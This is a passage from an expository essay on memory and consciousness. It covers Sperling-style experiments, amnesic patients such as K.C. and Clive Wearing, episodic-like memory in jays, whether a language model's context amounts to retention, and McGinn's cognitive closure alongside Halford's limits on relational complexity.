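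Michael Cohen, Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher disagree. In *What Is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?* (2016), they argue that people get a rich impression of a scene from a few detailed items and a summary of the rest. A person can see at a glance that a stadium is full of people, mostly in red, without seeing any particular face. Similarly, Sperling's participants may have experienced a few definite letters among rows of letter-like shapes. The other letters were still in iconic memory, but on this view the participants were not conscious of them until the tone directed attention to them.

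Both sides therefore agree that the brain briefly holds about nine letters, but they disagree about whether all nine are conscious before the tone. People's reports that they saw all the letters don't settle this, because they may have seen that every position was occupied without seeing what was in it. Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider (2009) found some support for this possibility. They repeated Sperling's task but sometimes put rotated or mirror-image letters in rows that people did not have to report. People often believed they had seen ordinary letters there, so they were filling in at least some of what they thought they saw.

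Cohen and other colleagues later tested how much colour people experience away from the centre of vision. People wearing virtual-reality headsets looked around lifelike scenes while a computer tracked their eyes and gradually removed the colour from everything outside the area where they were looking. In the most extreme condition, less than 5% of the display was in colour, and almost a third of participants failed to notice. This looks like further evidence that people experience less detail than they think, much as Yetter-Chappell argued about the lavender bottle at the edge of her vision.

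*An embarrassment of richnesses* answers that people can experience something without noticing it. The participants may have experienced colour throughout the scene and then stopped experiencing it at the edges, without noticing the change in their experience. If they attended to too little of the scene to notice it losing colour, they may also have missed the same loss in their experience. This reply is logically sound, but it makes Block's position harder to test, because people could then be wrong about their experience in almost any way.

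*In Situ Representations and Access Consciousness in Neural Blackboard or Workspace Architectures* describes an imaginary "perfect experiment" that Cohen and Dennett used to press this worry. Surgeons isolate the part of a woman's brain responsible for colour. It still receives signals from the eyes and responds normally to a red apple, but it can't send anything to the rest of the brain. She says that the apple has no colour, cannot sort it by colour and feels nothing about its colour. A theory that separates experience from access seems to imply that she experiences red anyway, although no test could confirm this and she herself would deny it.

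Block's case is stronger than that, because Sperling's participants could report any one row, though not all of them, whereas nothing the woman does could ever draw on the isolated signals. Someone could hold that an experience must be available for report but need not already be in working memory. On that view, all nine letters could be conscious, but the woman's red would not be. The experiments with odd letters and missing colour suggest that experience is less detailed than it seems, but they do not show that it is limited to four items.

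If Block is right, an animal with room for only one item in working memory might still see a whole meadow in detail, and its small store would limit only what it could do with what it saw. If Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher are right, the animal's experience would be poorer too, though perhaps not reduced to a single object, because the one item could be a summary such as "tall grass everywhere". Neither view gives a reason to think a creature with no retention would be aware of anything, since even the letters that Block counts as conscious are held in a store, if only for half a second.

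### Remembering what one did not see

People may be able to hold something in working memory without ever having been aware of it. In an experiment reported in *Working Memory Without Consciousness* (2011), David Soto, Teemu Mäntylä and Juha Silvanto briefly showed people a striped patch, followed at once by a pattern that made the patch hard to see. A few seconds later, they showed a second patch and asked whether its stripes were tilted clockwise or anticlockwise from the first. People did better than chance even on trials where they said they had not seen the first patch at all.

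Some researchers doubt that the memory was unconscious. A person might glimpse almost nothing, guess "tilted left", and then consciously remember the guess. People also differ in how much they need to see before they will say they saw something. At most, the experiment shows unconscious memory for one simple feature over a few seconds, not for anything as complex as a tune.

Still, the result complicates the test of consciousness that Birch and colleagues suggest for animals, in which a puff of air follows a tone after a gap. Psychologists call this *trace conditioning*, because the learner must keep a trace of the tone until the puff arrives. Robert Clark and Larry Squire (1998) compared it with delay conditioning, where the tone is still sounding when the puff comes. People learned to blink to a continuing tone whether or not they realised that it predicted the puff. When there was a gap,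 only those who realised this learned to blink.

If people can hold a pattern they aren't aware of seeing for several seconds, bridging a gap doesn't require awareness. An animal that passes the test has retained something, but to conclude that it was conscious of the tone, we also have to assume that its brain bridges the gap the way human brains do.

Tests on patients show how hard it is to check that assumption. In 2009 Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues found signs of trace conditioning in some people diagnosed as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware, but none in healthy people under anaesthetic. The patients may have had some awareness that their doctors had missed, or trace conditioning may not require awareness. The absence of conditioning under anaesthetic fits the first explanation slightly better, but anaesthetics also impair memory.

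### Seeing a colour change too early

In the colour-phi illusion, a red dot flashes in one place and then a green dot flashes a short distance away. People report a single dot that moves across and changes from red to green about halfway. Suppose the red dot is on for the first 150 milliseconds, the screen is blank for the next 50, and the green dot comes on at 200. The dot seems to turn green at around 175 milliseconds, before any green appears on the screen. People can't see the green flash before it happens, so it must affect how the preceding moments seem to them.

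Hoerl describes two explanations. In the "Stalinesque" explanation, named after Stalin's show trials, the brain holds back the red dot until the green one has arrived and then produces a false experience of movement. In the "Orwellian" explanation, people first correctly see two still dots, and the brain then replaces the memory with a false one, as officials rewrite history in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne argued in 1992 that there is no real difference between the two over such short intervals, because nothing marks the exact moment when a signal becomes conscious.

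Hoerl doubts that the brain invents a dot in between. When he watches a simple version of the illusion with one colour, he has an impression of movement, but nothing seems to occupy the midpoint. Similarly, in the waterfall illusion, people see motion although nothing seems to arrive in a new place.

All these explanations require retention, because a creature that kept nothing of the red dot would just see a green one. Birch and colleagues therefore suggest using the illusion to find out whether an animal's experience is a continuous stream or a series of fragments. Researchers could train the animal to respond in one way to a moving dot and in another to two separate flashes, and also to distinguish dots that change colour halfway from dots that don't. They could then show it the two coloured flashes with less and less time between them. If the animal began to respond as it does to a moving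 dot that changes colour, its brain would be joining separate signals into a single change, as human brains do. That would be good evidence about how the animal represents change, though someone who doubts that the animal is conscious could still say it does so unconsciously.

### A language model's context

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each new token depends on the context, which includes the conversation so far. When the model processes the note name E, its internal state is different after C than after G. It therefore has the kind of storage that the creature without retention lacks, but researchers disagree about how much this matters.

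*Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery* (2022) counts the context as a real form of continuity because the model carries it forward and updates it at every step, though this need not involve any experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) is more critical, describing feeding each output back in as "a very shallow form of iteration" and contrasting it with brains, in which many levels of processing influence one another at the same time.

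The most detailed discussion is Murray Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025). It starts from a passage in which James imagines a mind that is conscious only of the present instant, like a glow-worm's spark that lights up one point and leaves everything else dark. James thought that such a mind could conceivably make sensible speeches while being aware only of the word it was saying. Shanahan argues that a language model, if it were conscious, would not have to be like this, even though it computes each token separately. The context makes the recent past available at each step, and the model's task is to predict what comes next, so nothing in its design rules out an awareness of both. He also doubts that there has to be a fact about whether its awareness would be limited to the present instant. James's example implies that fluent speech doesn't prove that the speaker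 experiences it as continuous.

Shanahan thinks change would be harder for a model to experience than for an animal. An animal sees things move against a background that stays mostly the same, whereas each token a model receives may be quite unlike the one before. He compares the result to a necklace of beads in random colours. But if the model takes in the whole context at each step, it does have a stable background, because adding one token to a conversation of 1,000 leaves the first 1,000 unchanged.

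The context preserves the order of events better than their timing. Shanahan notes that a computer can stop for any length of time between two tokens without affecting the model's later output. The model is in the same state after a pause of a second as after a pause of a year, just as the creature without retention is in the same state whether E follows C or G. Unless something in the text gives the time, the model cannot be aware of how long the pause lasted.

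## Long-term memory and the awareness of one's own past and future

James's imagined creature, which perceives the last few seconds and recalls nothing older, would have less memory than any known patient. Even people with very severe amnesia know what a chair is and how to speak, both of which they learned long ago. The Canadian psychologist Endel Tulving explained such cases by dividing long-term memory into separate systems, and argued that each makes a different kind of awareness possible.

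### Remembering and knowing

Tulving (1985), in *Memory and Consciousness*, paired three memory systems with three kinds of consciousness:

- Procedural memory holds skills, such as riding a bicycle. It goes with *anoetic* (non-knowing) consciousness, in which a being responds to its present situation and is aware of nothing beyond it.
- Semantic memory holds facts. It goes with *noetic* (knowing) consciousness, which lets people think about absent things, such as the capital of Peru, without recalling when they learned about them.
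- Episodic memory holds particular events from a person's own past. It goes with *autonoetic* (self-knowing) consciousness, in which the person relives an event as something that happened to them.

People can know one part of an event and remember another. A woman may know from her parents that she went to France at the age of six, and remember being seasick on the ferry. Tulving asked healthy people to say, for each word they recognised from a list, whether they remembered seeing it or just knew that it had been there.

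*Toward a Theory of Episodic Memory* (Wheeler, Stuss and Tulving, 1997) describes autonoetic consciousness as awareness of one's whole existence in time, including the future. If this is right, someone who cannot relive past experiences should also have trouble imagining future ones.

### The man who could not say what he would do tomorrow

Tulving's main example was a patient he called N.N., whom later papers call K.C. A motorcycle accident in 1981, when K.C. was about 30, damaged large parts of his brain, including the hippocampus on both sides. People need the hippocampus to form new memories of events. K.C. could not remember a single event from his life, but he still knew many facts about it. He knew that he had graduated from high school, that he had visited New Orleans and that his brother had died.

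Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, quote the conversation that made K.C., who had amnesia, famous. When Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. paused for 15 seconds and said that he didn't know. He could repeat the question, so he hadn't forgotten it. He described his mind as blank and compared the attempt to looking for a chair in an empty room. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* reports a similar answer from H.M., who became amnesic after surgeons removed much of his hippocampus. Asked in 1992 what he thought he would do the next day, he replied "whatever is beneficial".

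Craver and colleagues think many writers go much too far in concluding that such patients are trapped in the present. They asked K.C. to place 15 events from his life on a timeline, and he put ten in the right order. Four of the other five were events he didn't know about, including three accidents that had knocked him unconscious. Someone guessing would order ten events correctly about once in 3.6 million attempts. But K.C. placed the events too close together and too close to the present, perhaps because he thought he was about ten years younger than he was.

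He also understood that time passes. He said that nobody can change the past, that a murderer can never undo the murder, and that people can change the future "by doing different things". So he had noetic awareness of his own past and future, though he could not relive his past or picture his future.

Craver and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument. K.C. might have used the language of time competently without appreciating what it means for a life, much as people born blind can use visual metaphors. If so, he might have lived for immediate pleasure or felt that nothing he did mattered. But on a standard questionnaire, he scored in the lowest 1% of people for living for present pleasure, and only slightly higher for fatalism. His highest scores were for feeling positive about his past and thinking ahead.

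His choices about money agreed with these answers. Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Psychologists often describe this with the formula

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D is the delay and V is how much the person would accept today instead. The number k measures impatience. With a k of 0.25 a year, $2,000 in four years is worth $1,000 now. For someone who cared only about the present, k would be enormous, and a k of 10 would reduce the same reward to about $49. Someone who ignored time altogether would have a k of 0 and always choose the larger sum. K.C. did neither. Craver and colleagues report that his choices, over delays of up to ten years, fell well within the range of 18 healthy people.

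The researchers also tested K.C. on the Allais paradox. In the classic version, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These preferences are inconsistent by the usual rules of decision theory, because the second pair is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option. One explanation is that people foresee how much they would regret giving up a certain million and getting nothing. K.C. showed the effect as strongly as healthy people did. This is weaker evidence than his choices about delay, since people may overvalue certainty without foreseeing any regret. When K.C. had to name a regret of his own, he couldn't think of one.

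### Imagining a scene

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, tested whether the loss extends beyond a person's own future. They asked ten healthy people and five patients with damage to both hippocampi to imagine ten situations and describe them in as much detail as possible. Seven were everyday scenes, such as a beach or a museum, and three were events that might happen to them, such as the next Christmas.

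| Measure (average) | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Overall richness, out of 60 | 27.5 | 45.1 |
| Statements about where things were | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| How well the scene held together | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Feeling of being there, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

The patients mentioned fewer things of every kind, and they often described what they imagined as a collection of separate images. But they felt almost as strongly as healthy people that they were present in the imagined scenes. Hassabis and colleagues acknowledge that the patients may have judged this by a lower standard because they had no richer experiences to compare it with. Forgetting the task doesn't explain their difficulty, since they had a written reminder and didn't repeat themselves. One patient did no better when the researchers gave him relevant pictures, sounds and smells.

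The patients had as much trouble imagining a beach on no particular date as imagining next Christmas. Maguire and Mullally (2013), in *The Hippocampus*, therefore argue that the hippocampus's main function is to construct scenes, and that remembering and imagining events both depend on doing so. On their account, K.C. understood what "tomorrow" meant, but his mind went blank when he tried to picture it because he could not construct any scene.

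In 2010, however, Larry Squire and colleagues reported that patients with damage apparently confined to the hippocampus could imagine future events in normal detail. These patients had trouble remembering recent events but could describe events from long ago. Squire's group thinks that patients who cannot imagine the future probably have damage outside the hippocampus as well. Defenders of the scene theory can reply that Squire's patients may have had enough working hippocampus left to imagine future events.

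P01, one of the five patients in the 2007 experiment, partly supports this reply. He was severely amnesic but imagined scenes normally. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, found the same pattern in Jon, who had been amnesic since early in life. Both men had lost about half the volume of each hippocampus, and brain scans showed activity in what remained. But their cases also count against a simple link between memory and imagination. Both had very poor memory for events, so a person evidently doesn't need a stock of retrievable memories to imagine a scene.

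People with amnesia who cannot construct scenes in their minds still seem able to think about what might have happened. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, gave patients accounts of complex events and found that they could work out plausible alternatives about as well as healthy people. They could add elements, rearrange them and change their order in time. Patients can grasp how events are related, which is structural content, without being able to construct a scene of them, much as Descartes could understand a thousand-sided figure but not picture it.

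### Clive Wearing

In 1985, a viral infection destroyed the hippocampus of the British musician Clive Wearing. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) reports that he forgot events within seconds and could not imagine his future, but he could hold a conversation, play the organ and conduct a choir. Conducting requires hearing how one phrase leads to the next, so he must have retained the music for at least a few seconds. For the rest, he relied on knowledge and skills he had acquired before his illness.

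Wearing kept a diary in which he repeatedly wrote that he was now awake for the first time. When he came across earlier entries saying the same thing, he crossed them out or insisted that he had not been conscious when he wrote them. His wife, Deborah, said he greeted her joyfully, as if after a long absence, when she had been out of the room for only minutes.

These are not signs of a dim or empty present. Nobody who watched him play would conclude that he had been unconscious a minute earlier, although he said so. His mistake shows that failing to remember any experience is unreliable evidence that there was none. Tulving's term "anoetic" doesn't fit him either, because he could think about music, England and his wife when they were not in front of him. But he could not connect the present moment to the preceding hour.

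Wearing's case is a poor guide to what amnesia generally feels like. He was often agitated and in despair, especially in the early years, and Craver and colleagues suggest that he may have had trouble controlling his impulses. K.C., who had been something of a daredevil before his accident, became quiet and content. He accurately described his new personality rather than his old one, so he had learned something about himself without remembering any of the events that showed it.

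### Jays that remember what, where and when

In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested whether scrub-jays, which hide food and come back for it later, remember particular events. They let the birds hide peanuts, which keep for a long time, and wax worms, which the birds prefer but which soon rot. After four hours, the jays searched mainly where they had hidden worms. After 124 hours, those that had learned that worms rot searched mainly for peanuts, while jays that had had no chance to learn this still looked for worms. The experimenters had removed all the food before the birds returned, so smell could not have guided them. The jays must have kept some record of what they had hidden, where, and how long ago.

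Clayton and Dickinson called this "episodic-like" memory because they had no evidence about whether the birds consciously relived anything. Davies and Clayton list further results that make simple habit an unlikely explanation. The jays could distinguish two occasions when they had hidden the same food in the same place. They could also apply new information about how fast a food rots to food they had already hidden.

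Whether this counts as episodic memory depends partly on the definition. Tulving explains in *Episodic Memory* that he first defined it by the kind of material people remember, and later by self, subjective time and autonoetic consciousness. The jays come close to meeting the early definition, which required dated events and their relations in space and time. De Brigard doubts in *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness* that autonoetic consciousness is a scientifically valid notion, and argues that episodic memory wouldn't require it even if it were. On this view, a jay could have episodic memory without reliving anything, but whether it relives hiding the worm would still be an open question.

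The jay may instead know the facts without recalling the event. A shopper may know that there is yoghurt at the back of the fridge and that she bought it on Monday, without remembering the trip to the shop. K.C. knew what had happened in his life, and in what order, without reliving any of it. The jay might even judge how old a store is by how much its record of the store has faded.

Researchers have tried to make this explanation harder to defend by asking animals "unexpected questions" about details they had no reason to learn, because an animal that expects a test can decide in advance what to do and remember only the decision. Davies and Clayton report that dolphins could recall where something had happened and which experimenter was involved, without any training to notice either. In another experiment, cuttlefish could indicate whether they had seen or smelled a particular food, which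 suggests that they keep some information about how they perceived it.

These results rule out several simple explanations, but an animal could still know incidental facts about an event, or facts about its own senses, without reliving the event. A person can know that she heard about a fire on the radio without reliving the broadcast. If reliving an event helps an animal act by supplying information, the same information in another form could produce the same action. In humans, the main evidence of reliving is what people say about it, and no non-verbal sign is generally accepted. Davies and Clayton add that humans fail some tests of episodic-like memory, and that doing well on one test does not reliably predict doing well on another.

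Brain recordings may eventually help. Birch and colleagues point out that imagining a walk across a room takes people about as long as the walk itself. An animal that rehearsed events at their original speed would be doing something strikingly similar. Davies and Clayton describe rat recordings that partly fit this. Some neurons in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in a particular place, and while it rests they often fire in sequences that retrace a route at about the speed of the original run. This shows that the brain retrieves the route, but retrieval can happen without any experience of remembering.

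Birds raise an extra difficulty because their hippocampus receives less information from the areas that combine the senses. A jay's memory of hiding a worm could therefore be conscious but much less rich than a person's. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (Veit, Browning and colleagues, 2025) describes some evidence of consciousness in crows, from an experiment in which researchers trained two crows to report whether they had seen a very faint light. A late burst of activity in the birds' brains seemed to reflect whether they had consciously seen it. But the experiment tested perception of a light shown a moment earlier, so it doesn't show whether crows consciously remember an event from last week.

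### Whether crows and jays plan

Tulving proposed a test of foresight based on an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams that she is at a party where everyone is eating chocolate pudding, but she can't have any because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. An animal would pass the "spoon test" if it used one past experience to prepare for a future need somewhere else.

Corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens and jays, have provided the best evidence so far that animals can plan for the future. Scrub-jays hid more food in places where they had learned not to expect breakfast, but Canada jays did not. Some jays also seemed to store food for later hunger while they were full, which would contradict the hypothesis that only humans can plan for a need they do not currently feel. Ravens chose tools or tokens they would need later for tasks they would never meet in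 the wild. Critics argue that simpler kinds of learning could explain some of this behaviour, and researchers who repeated one of the jay experiments did not get the same result.

In a more recent experiment, New Caledonian crows used what they had learned earlier to prepare differently for different possible futures. This result is harder to dismiss because researchers from opposite sides of the debate designed the experiment together and registered their plan in advance. Unlike similar experiments with apes, the experiment controlled for simple association. Davies and Clayton consider the result among the strongest evidence of planning in any animal.

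Kaufmann (2021) argues in *Experience-Specific Dimensions of Consciousness* that laboratory tests can underestimate animals, since an animal may have no motive to show what it can do. She describes Santino, a zoo chimpanzee who collected stones, hid them near the visitors' area and later threw them at people. He was calm while he gathered the stones and agitated when he threw them, so his preparations did not just express his mood at the time.

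None of this establishes that the animals picture the future, since K.C. chose sensibly between rewards years apart even though his mind was blank about the next day. A crow may know which tool it will need without imagining itself using it. An animal could also relive the past vividly and still plan poorly.

### Whether pain is worse without a past or future

Whether a being is confined to the present matters morally. Some people think such a being would suffer less than a human, because it could not dread an injury beforehand or brood on it afterwards. In *Animal Liberation*, the philosopher Peter Singer imagines scientists kidnapping adults from parks for painful experiments. Everyone who entered a park would be afraid, and this fear would add to the suffering caused by the experiments themselves. Animals that did not know what was coming would not have this fear.

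Singer also recognised that lack of understanding can make suffering worse. A captor can tell a prisoner of war that he will go home when the fighting ends, but can't reassure a captured wild animal. In 2011 the philosopher Sahar Akhtar argued more generally that pain can be worse for animals than for people. A person in pain can often offset it by looking forward to its end, remembering feeling well and thinking about something else that matters to her, but a being that can do none of these things has no such relief.

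Which effect is larger depends on the pain. Suppose a pain has a badness of 10 in itself for both a person and a being confined to the present. With invented numbers for everything else:

| Pain | Person's dread beforehand | Effect of knowing how long it will last | Total for the person | Total for the other being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection announced a week ahead | +5 | −3 | 12 | 10 |
| Sudden cramp that soon passes | 0 | −3 | 7 | 10 |
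| Illness that will not get better | 0 | +4 | 14 | 10 |

Neither side is right about every pain. Akhtar's argument is most convincing for short pains that come without warning, but it is weak when applied to a person who knows the pain will never stop.

Both arguments also apply fully only to a being that can neither imagine its future nor know facts about it, so lacking episodic memory is not enough. A dental patient can dread an appointment, or take comfort in knowing that the drilling will stop within a minute, without picturing either. K.C. could have done both if someone had told him what was coming and he hadn't forgotten it. If jays know facts about the future but do not imagine it, they might also feel some dread and some comfort.

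An animal that cannot relive a bad experience may still feel worse because of it. Davies and Clayton describe rats that had received one mild shock at a spot on a track. When the rats approached the spot again, the neurons that represented it became active before they got there, and the rats turned back. A rat could feel afraid at that moment without recalling the shock. Moods can also outlast their causes. Veit and colleagues report that ravens judged an ambiguous signal more pessimistically after watching a companion in a bad mood.

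A pain harms the person who feels it even if they later forget it. If a patient screamed during an operation and a drug then erased her memory of it, her doctors could not reasonably say that nothing bad had happened to her. Wearing's diary supports the same conclusion, since he was conscious during hours when he later denied having been conscious.

### Which contents depend on long-term memory

K.C. and Wearing both had normal memories for decades before their amnesia. Like the woman who loses her sight at forty and can still picture red, they can't show what someone who had never had episodic memory would be aware of. Jon is better evidence because his hippocampus was damaged so early. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues reported that he and two other young people with similar damage could not reliably remember what they had done that day, but had attended ordinary schools, learned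 to speak and read, and acquired a normal or nearly normal store of facts. People can apparently learn a great deal about the world, including the concepts of past and future, with very little memory of events. But Jon's hippocampus still partly works, so his case doesn't show that people could learn this much with no memory of events at all.

A person needs episodic memory, almost by definition, to be aware of a particular past event as she lived through it. She also seems to need it to regret an act as something she remembers doing, though she could regret an act she had only heard about. Imagining rich scenes probably depends on some of the same brain machinery, but P01 and Jon could do it without being able to remember much, so it may not require memory itself.

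Semantic memory supports far more. Without it, K.C. could not have known that he had a brother, understood what a year is or cared about money he would receive in ten years. A being that lost facts and skills as well as events would not recognise a chair as a chair. If it still retained the last few seconds, then like James's creature, it could feel a pain continue without ever knowing that it had felt one before.

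## Whether some thoughts are beyond a mind's capacity

K.C. could not remember any event from his life but still understood what a year is. A monkey has working eyes, ears and memory, yet presumably no monkey will ever understand what an electron is. McGinn used the monkey example to suggest that there may be something people can't understand either.

McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. The property is no less real because a mind is closed to it. Monkeys, for example, contain electrons whether or not they can think about them. Closure can also vary between types of mind, as elementary arithmetic is closed to armadillos but not to people. McGinn calls a problem absolutely closed only if no possible mind could solve it.

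Many questions are unanswered for reasons other than closure. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) point out that nobody can observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but any other being in the same place would have the same problem, however clever it was. A mind also isn't closed to something just because it lacks the time, money or interest to find out.

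### A mind that can think only of what it perceives

People cannot see ultraviolet light, but they have a concept of it, so being unable to perceive something (perceptual closure) doesn't always make a mind unable to conceive of it (cognitive closure). McGinn imagines a mind in which it always does and calls it a *Humean mind*, because it works as Hume thought human minds do, with every simple idea copied from an impression. Such a mind could notice that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises when the gas gets hotter, and wonder why. But it could not understand the explanation, which involves molecules hitting the walls, because it could never perceive a molecule and so could never think of one. McGinn expects that a fairly intelligent Humean mind would find the physical world permanently baffling.

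Physics shows that people can form hypotheses about things they cannot perceive. McGinn suggests that they arrived at the concept of a molecule by imagining much smaller things of the same general kind as the objects they see. A defender of Hume could reply that this only alters familiar ideas, which Hume's theory allows. But that reply doesn't cover a property of electrons called spin, which is quite unlike the spinning of a ball and which physicists understand mainly through equations.

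McGinn thinks Locke was right about a general point, that human minds must work in *some* particular way and nothing guarantees that this way can answer every question people can ask. Locke's more specific claim about matter now looks wrong. He thought the true science of matter would always be out of reach, because people's ideas of matter depend so heavily on perception.

McGinn's own candidate for an unanswerable question is how brains produce consciousness. Besides his argument about bats and concepts of experience, he argues that people can't find the answer through introspection or by studying the brain. Introspection reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Studying the brain reveals only things arranged in space, and the hypotheses people form to explain those things will introduce only more spatial things. A larger brain wouldn't help if it still formed its concepts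 in these ways. In *Against McGinn's Mysterianism* (2016), Erhan Demircioğlu objects that this argument undermines McGinn's belief that consciousness has a natural explanation. If the property of the brain that explains consciousness isn't spatial, it is hard to see what makes it natural.

### How a small capacity could rule out a kind of thought

McGinn's argument is about the sources of concepts. A mind might also be unable to think something because it cannot relate enough things at once. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) measure the difficulty of a thought by the number of variables a person has to relate at the same time. "Bigger than" relates two things, a love triangle relates three, and a proportion such as 1/2 = 3/6 relates four.

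One of their examples shows how a limit on this number could exclude a kind of thought. Imagine a mind that can relate only two things at a time and needs to remember three facts:

- John played tennis at the school.
- John played football at the park.
- Mark played football at the park.

It can store one set of pairs for who played what, and another for which game took place where. Combining these pairs gives the original three facts and nothing else. But suppose Mark also played football at the school. The pairs now link John with football, and football with the school, so they wrongly imply that John played football at the school. Storing who played where as well won't help, because John did play tennis at the school. Even with room for a million pairs, this mind couldn't tell whether John played football there. To do that, it needs a single thought that relates a person, a game and a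 place.

People seem to manage about four variables at once. Halford and colleagues give the example "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." Its words are all easy, and it means that the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. But to work out who slept, who met whom and who saw whom, English speakers have to fill five roles more or less at once. When people rated sentences with one to five such roles, they called some of those with four or five incomprehensible, and 88% of these judgements were about sentences with five.

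Halford and other colleagues later tested the limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), using graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on others. In an interaction of three factors (coffee, tiredness and time of day), for instance, coffee might help tired drivers but not rested ones, and this difference might appear only at night. People were slower and less accurate with four factors than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. Their confidence also fell, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information too much information* (2005). The researchers concluded that four variables are the limit. Under the counting method in their earlier paper, the outcome, such as how well people drive, would also count as a variable and the limit would be five, so the estimate is only approximate.

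Halford and colleagues' figure is close to the three to five meaningful items that *The Magical Mystery Four* gives as the limit of working memory. But storing items is not the same as relating them. Someone adding 79 and 86 in their head has to keep one partial result while working out another. Halford and colleagues also drew on memory research to reach their figure, so the agreement between the two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks.

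Their models of networks of nerve cells suggest why the limit might be so low. In one model, the number of units needed to represent a relation is

n^(v+1)

where n is the number of units that represent each item and v is the number of variables. (The extra 1 is for the relation itself.) If n is 10, relating two variables takes 1,000 units, four take 100,000 and five take a million. Each further variable makes the network ten times larger.

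Yet physicists and accountants deal with far more than four variables. Halford and colleagues describe two ways around the limit. One is *chunking*, which treats several things as one. Speed depends on distance and time, but a driver can read it off a dial as a single quantity. A student can then define acceleration using speed, and force using acceleration, without relating more than four variables at once. But while speed is a single chunk, the student cannot see how it depends on distance and time without unpacking it. The other way is to divide a task into steps, as people do when they count peas in a box.

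### Counting brackets

Extra memory and time might let a mind think new kinds of thought, or only longer ones. Matching brackets is a simple test case. A program that reads formulas has to check that every opening bracket has a closing one, as in (()()), so it must keep track of the depth, which is the number of brackets currently open.

Take a device with four distinguishable internal states and nothing to write on. It can use one state for each of the depths 0, 1, 2 and 3. When it reaches depth 4, it has to reuse one of these states, say the one for depth 1. It is then in the same state after (((( as after a single opening bracket. If one closing bracket follows, the strings are

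(((() and

The second is complete and the first still has three brackets open, but the device must classify both the same way, so it gets one of them wrong. By the same argument, a device with n states can distinguish at most n depths, counting zero. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 settings and so can distinguish 1,024 depths, and twenty can distinguish more than a million, but there is always a greater depth that the device cannot distinguish from another.

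With unlimited paper, a very simple device can check brackets nested to any depth. It writes a stroke for each opening bracket and rubs one out for each closing bracket. The string is correct if there is a stroke to rub out for every closing bracket and none are left at the end. This doesn't break the rule about states, because the strokes are part of the whole system's state.

Extra paper helps only a device whose procedure can use it. Suppose one device has a fixed list of every correctly matched string of up to six brackets. Another adds a stroke for each opening bracket and erases one for each closing bracket, but it has room for only three strokes and rejects a string if it runs out of room. The two give the same answers on strings of up to six brackets, because no correct string that short has more than three brackets open at once. With as much paper as it needs, the second device can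 check any string by the same procedure, while the first needs a new procedure to check anything longer than six brackets. Similarly, people who know how to add can add thousand-digit numbers if they have enough paper, but giving a monkey pencil and paper doesn't enable it to work out long division.

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine with a fixed set of internal states and an unlimited tape that, given the right instructions, could carry out any computation that any other such machine could. If thinking is a kind of computation, a person with enough paper and patience could in principle carry out every step of any other mind's thinking. But carrying out the steps might not be enough to have the thought. Someone who did a bat brain's calculations on paper would presumably not learn what sonar is like.

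### Whether language makes people different from monkeys

In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), Dennett argues that the monkey is a bad example because it understands neither a question about electrons nor the answer: "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit." People, however, understand the questions about consciousness quite well. To make his case, Dennett says, McGinn should produce a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand its answer.

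The Humean mind would be such a creature, since it can ask why hot gas presses harder on its container, but it is imaginary. McGinn also mentions children, who can often see a problem without being able to follow the solution. Most of them can follow it once they grow up, so they are not closed to it in principle. Dennett's demand therefore remains unmet. This doesn't prove that no such creature could exist, but it does mean that the best-known example of closure is not the kind McGinn needs.

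Dennett thinks language is what makes the difference. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose ideas McGinn builds on, had both stressed that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences. Dennett asks why these shouldn't include the sentences that best express the solution to the problem of consciousness. But an unlimited number of sentences need not cover everything. There are infinitely many even numbers, and none of them is 7. English speakers in 1700 could form endless sentences without being able to say anything about electrons. (The sentence about the boy, the girl and the man also suggests that people cannot really take in every grammatical sentence, at least not in their heads.)

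Language helps more because people can extend it. Physicists introduced the word "electron", explained it with words and equations they already had, and taught it to others. Nobody has shown that every possible concept can be reached this way, but judging by the history of science, people have a much better record of reaching new concepts than monkeys do.

### Paper, machines and other people

Dennett also thinks that McGinn pays too little attention to tools. He says that unaided human brains probably could not grasp even long division, let alone calculus, and that people manage both by doing much of the work on paper. Computers extend their abilities further. The physicist Richard Feynman, who said that nobody understands quantum physics, spent many of his last days exploring how huge parallel computers might expand physicists' imaginations.

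A mind can learn from other people what it could not work out for itself. Halford and colleagues note that someone who cannot grasp the structure of a task cannot plan how to divide it into steps, but can still learn the steps from a teacher. Even the mind that handles only pairs could use a numbered list of matches. If the list pairs match 4 with Mark, with football and with the school, the mind can look up one pair at a time. It could not have made the list itself, because numbering a match requires considering the player, the game and the place together.

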